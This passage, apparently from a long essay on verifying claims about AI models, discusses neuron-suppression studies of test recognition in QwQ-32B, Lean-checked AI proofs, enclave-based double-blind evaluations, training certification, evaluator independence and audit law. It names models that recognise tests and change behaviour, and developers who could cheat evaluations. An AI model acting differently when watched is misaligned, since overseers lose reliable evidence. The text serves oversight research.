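Another difficulty is that suppressing a model's recognition of tests can also directly alter the behavior being tested. Feng and colleagues found neurons whose activity changed when a model called QwQ-32B wrote that it might be in a test. Holding 5,000 of them at their usual level almost eliminated such statements, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Holding the selected neurons also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. This drop does not show that the model had been refusing because it thought it was being tested, since the same neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers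 preserved that contribution and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back, so much of the apparent effect of awareness had come from weakening refusal itself.

Procedural consensus was supposed to let people agree without a shared explanation, but interpreting this result seems to require one. Anyone with the weights can hold the same neurons steady and count the refusals, and a sceptic about interpretability would get the same number. However, the claim that the model refuses less *because it no longer recognises the test* depends on an account of what those neurons do, and people who reject the account can reject the claim. The account can be much narrower than a settled theory, since it only has to cover one signal and its effects, not the whole model. Researchers can also calibrate it against a planted sign, as Donnelly and colleagues did, though such a sign may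 not resemble recognition that arises in ordinary training.

Testers can avoid most of this dependence by using internal readings only to choose tests, not to interpret the results. If a probe responds strongly to one scenario, they can rewrite the scenario until the response fades, run both versions and compare how often the behaviour occurs. A mistaken probe would then waste some of their work but would not put a false claim in their report. If the two rates match each other and the rate in real use, people who dispute what the probe detects can still accept that the model behaves alike in all three settings. Nobody can yet make the comparison with real use for dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in records, so the fifth premise remains an assumption for such behaviour.

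## Witnesses for models that outsiders cannot inspect

The argument's sixth premise is that independent parties get enough access to do the checking. How much access they need depends on the claim. Anyone can check a mathematical proof that a model has written, because everything that matters is on the page. Outsiders need evidence of what happened on a company's computers to check that it ran a particular test on a particular model. They must also trust whoever designed and marked the test if they are to rely on the score. A judgement about conduct, such as whether a model has been misleading its developer's staff, may rest on internal records and one investigator's reading of them.

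### A proof whose author does not matter

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. In the new algorithm, the exponent is at most a constant times *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*). This grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

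Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was "safe to assume now" that the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof. Accepting the result did not require trusting OpenAI, because the company had also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every step in a Lean proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and a fairly small program, the *kernel*, checks each step regardless of how the model found the proof. Anyone can download the files and run the checker, and people who distrust the standard kernel can use one written by someone else.

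Mathematicians used to need much more trust than this. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and relied on their authors and on others who had "hopefully" read them. Experts can also miss errors. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), László Babai's celebrated algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired.

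A person still has to read the theorem, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, not that this statement matches the one in the paper. OpenAI's file proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in the exponent instead of log log *n*. Szeider compared the two the day after the announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result for this weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation and had other copies of the same models compare its Lean proof with the printed one. This is weaker evidence than a human reading, since copies of one model are likely to misread the same things, but Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that a person could check it.

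Another gap was that both companies' Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, published further checks that close this gap, though some of the connecting steps are still in prose. Such gaps are common because a step that is obvious to a person can be laborious to formalise. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), where he needed to show that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on bits in a reasonable time. He did not mention this in the proof he wrote for people, but it is very complicated to state and prove in Lean.

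A checked proof also doesn't show whether the theorem is useful. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lean also accepts correct proofs whether or not their results are new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the answers were already on the internet.

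People therefore still have work to do after the machine has finished. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that the company asked outside experts to organise their study. For the refutation, the experts are Ryan Williams and the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, all working without payment or a secrecy agreement. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, which help readers see why the theorem is true. Boyle would have kept that explanation separate from the fact that the theorem is true.

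### How two parties can share a result and keep their secrets

A benchmark score depends on a run on somebody's computer and, like most claims about models, is not a theorem. For a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights secret, and the evaluators may want to keep their questions secret too.

A secure enclave protects both secrets by running the test in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. The method also uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

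Trask and colleagues use these tools in a procedure they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed statement of which software is running is the *attestation*. Each party supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
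3. Each party compares the hashes with those it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can work out the right hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution.
4. If the hashes match, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. Both encrypt their material so that only the program inside the enclave can read it.
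5. Each party reads the other's code before approving it. Either may black out trade secrets, but the blacked-out parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Both parties then know which software produced the result. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is not public. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the company renting out the computer will not conspire against them.

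The pilot, reported in November 2026, used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed the questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI companies, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

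The evaluators had to trust Google much more than the procedure requires. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact version of the operating system either, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The protection also depends on the cloud company having no wish to help the developer cheat, but Google was both the developer and the cloud company. Trask and colleagues disclose the technical gaps and plan to close them. Until they do, the arrangement protects well against the questions leaking into training data by accident, but much less well against a developer determined to read them.

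### Is this the model that somebody tested?

A customer who reads a good safety score cannot tell whether the model answering today is the one that was tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the use of enclaves to this problem. After the test, the chip signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave posts it to a public log. When the customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which checks that the hash of the weights matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

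The prototype ran a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors, because the enclaves it used could not include the graphics chips that normally run language models. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on comparable processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave's cost would rule out large tests, but newer graphics chips support enclaves, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

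The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the full version, running on the graphics chip, scored 58.9%. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but this does not make an audit of the copy a good guide to the original.

Readers of the attestation have to trust the hardware vendor, which for this prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. That makes a result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one vendor's enclave would expose the weights and the questions. Researchers have found several such flaws in existing enclaves.

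### Certifying what a model learnt from

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to certify the training itself to guard against contamination. For each small update to the weights, their software records fingerprints of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data used. Every record includes the previous record's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. After recording an update, the software decides at random whether to replay it. It replays about 1% of updates from the declared data and checks that the outcome matches.

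If a replay always exposes a false record, someone who made *k* false updates would escape detection with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 false updates and less than 1% for 500. Liu and Sharma almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough of it to change a model's behaviour, but their tests spread the extra data evenly over the run. Someone who could fit the extra data into ten updates would escape about 90% of the time, so the method protects best against large-scale contamination.

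The largest model they trained this way had two billion weights, and the biggest commercial models have hundreds of times more. Certification increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. University researchers and developers of open-weight models can handle this overhead. But customers who can use a model only through an API cannot run the checks, which require the weights and, for some questions, the training data. The search for a test question in the data also looks for exact matches, so it would miss a reworded one.

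The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computers. Its code is scrambled to make it hard to copy or alter, which is a weaker safeguard than a secret built into a chip. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that an independent service should hold the signing key, because researchers who held it could certify anything. Their system signs a record of each experiment's code, settings, results and hardware activity, and counts every run it observes, including failures. This would help with selective reporting, such as Meta's 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, but a company could still test versions on unmonitored computers and submit only the best one for certification.

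None of these systems can show that a test was worth running. If evaluators had used an enclave for the hacking exercise whose instructions named the wrong file, the chip would still have signed the spoiled score. An enclave also does not stop a model from recognising a test. People still have to judge whether the test measures what its makers say it does.

### Two gold medals

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

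OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. Google DeepMind instead submitted its proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators, who used the criteria they apply to pupils. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which are not public, and that losing a single point would have meant silver instead of gold.

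Luong was right that the coordinators were better witnesses to a medal score. OpenAI had chosen its own markers, and they had to decide without the guidelines how many points to deduct for a small gap in an argument. But it matters much less who marks a proof first when the proof is public, and OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for a mistake that should have lost a point.

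Neither set of markers could verify how the proofs were produced. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether any person had helped. An enclave could have supplied some of the missing evidence by attesting that a model with a given hash had received the problems and produced the proofs with no other input.

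### Outside evaluators

To judge a model's conduct, somebody has to read transcripts, question staff and decide what to look for next. Hobbes complained that the master of the Royal Society's room decided who could enter it. A developer that picks its own evaluators has the same control over who can examine its model. The table compares four arrangements.

| Witness | Access | Funding | Publication | Who chose the witness |
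|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | British government | Publishes its own reports | The government created it, but developers decide which models to submit |
| METR | From API access to employee-like access at Anthropic | Donations, with some free use of models | Varies: OpenAI had to approve the 2025 report on GPT-5 | The developer |
| AVERI, in the enclave pilot | The model's answers, but not its weights | Donations | Jointly with Google | AVERI and Google, by agreement |
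| OpenAI and Anthropic, testing each other in 2025 | API, with some safeguards relaxed | Each paid for its own tests | Each published its own findings | Each other |

UK AISI relies on developers for cooperation, though not for money, so a developer that disliked its reports could stop submitting models. UK AISI has still published awkward findings, such as how often Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test.

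METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report, because the company had shared sensitive information. The disclosure was candid, and it gives readers a reason to discount the report somewhat. A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer can veto it, since the public might never have seen an unfavourable one. METR now has wider access at Anthropic, which should make its judgements better informed, but readers also need to know whether it can publish them without permission.

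Competing AI companies have the skill to test each other's models and a motive to find faults, so their praise is more convincing than their criticism. In 2025, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model had behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, which it had no commercial reason to say. But both companies benefit when the public trusts AI, and each wants the other to be gentle when testing its models. Their tests of each other are therefore useful, but cannot replace those of an evaluator with no product to sell.

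### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons for limiting what outsiders see. Every laboratory that holds a copy of a model's weights is another place from which a spy or a criminal could steal them. Publishing full results would make a test easier to check, but some results are dangerous. A full log from a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might contain usable instructions, and a list of the prompts that got past its safeguards would help others get past them.

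These are reasons to restrict who sees the evidence, but they do not justify leaving the developer as its only witness. Government evaluators with security clearance can read a dangerous log, and evaluators can test a model in an enclave without exposing its weights. A developer can also publish the hash of a secret log on the day of the test, so that an inspector who obtains the log a year later can check whether anyone has altered it. LIGO's sealed envelope served a similar purpose by fixing the details of the false signal before the analysts had finished. A hash cannot show that the log was accurate to begin with, so the evaluator would also want an attestation of the run that produced it.

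Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has withheld something because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, so the company should not make the final decision about what to remove. The evaluator could decide after hearing the company's reasons, and could publicly disclose what kind of material is missing and who asked for its removal.

### What the law requires

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much checking to allow, but legislators have begun to change this. Illinois's SB 315 is the first U.S. state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

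Other American laws rely more on disclosure. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with these documents, but the company still writes them.

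The European Union's code of practice asks for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it means a shortage weakens the rule.

Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, and evidence from another industry suggests that this can make audits less accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them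 from a central fund and remeasured a sample of the chimneys. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several rules together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But a regulator could apply all of them to AI audits, including the repeat measurements if auditors kept complete logs.

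An annual audit is also slow for companies that release several models a year. It can check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, which change less often than its models, but somebody will still have to test each new model. As of December 2026, developers still largely decide how closely outsiders can examine their closed models. The sixth premise therefore holds only for the models and claims that developers have agreed to let outsiders examine.

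### Can evaluators still tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Even an evaluator with full access has to be able to recognise mistakes, which is getting harder as models overtake human experts. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". For some questions, the only people able to judge an answer may be the few who could have written the question. A proof checker solves this problem only when someone has stated the claim formally.

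*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives human judges less to check. A person may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is right, but can often confirm that a particular counterexample refutes a particular step. In this method, models write questions, answer each other's, and allege specific errors in the answers. The two sides can debate an alleged error, and a panel of other models votes on it. If the panel is not unanimous, a human decides whether that error is real. An answer counts as correct if no alleged error in it has been upheld.

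Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 answers. The ranking largely agreed with the models' results in three competitions written by people, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. To imitate a future in which judges are much weaker than the models, they replaced the people who settled disputes with old models such as GPT-3.5. The ranking hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. Since GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the eight at answering the questions, this result supports the idea that judging a specific error takes much less ability than avoiding one.

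The human judges could use language models to help them understand the problems, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'. A wrong answer can also survive because no critic noticed the error. The researchers looked for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, since at least one answer in a contradictory pair must be wrong. They found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. Among the strongest models the rate was at most 0.4%. Those models may have been nearly always right, but this check would miss any mistake that two of them shared.

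The method works where a wrong answer contains an error somebody can point to, as in mathematics and much of programming. In other fields, evaluators may be able to judge the result without following the reasoning, as people could with the antibiotic halicin and the laser that vaporised concrete. Evaluation is hardest when an answer has neither an error that evaluators could point to nor an early, visible result. For example, a model's plan for controlling a more powerful successor might look sound to every expert who read it, and nobody could safely try it to find out whether it worked.
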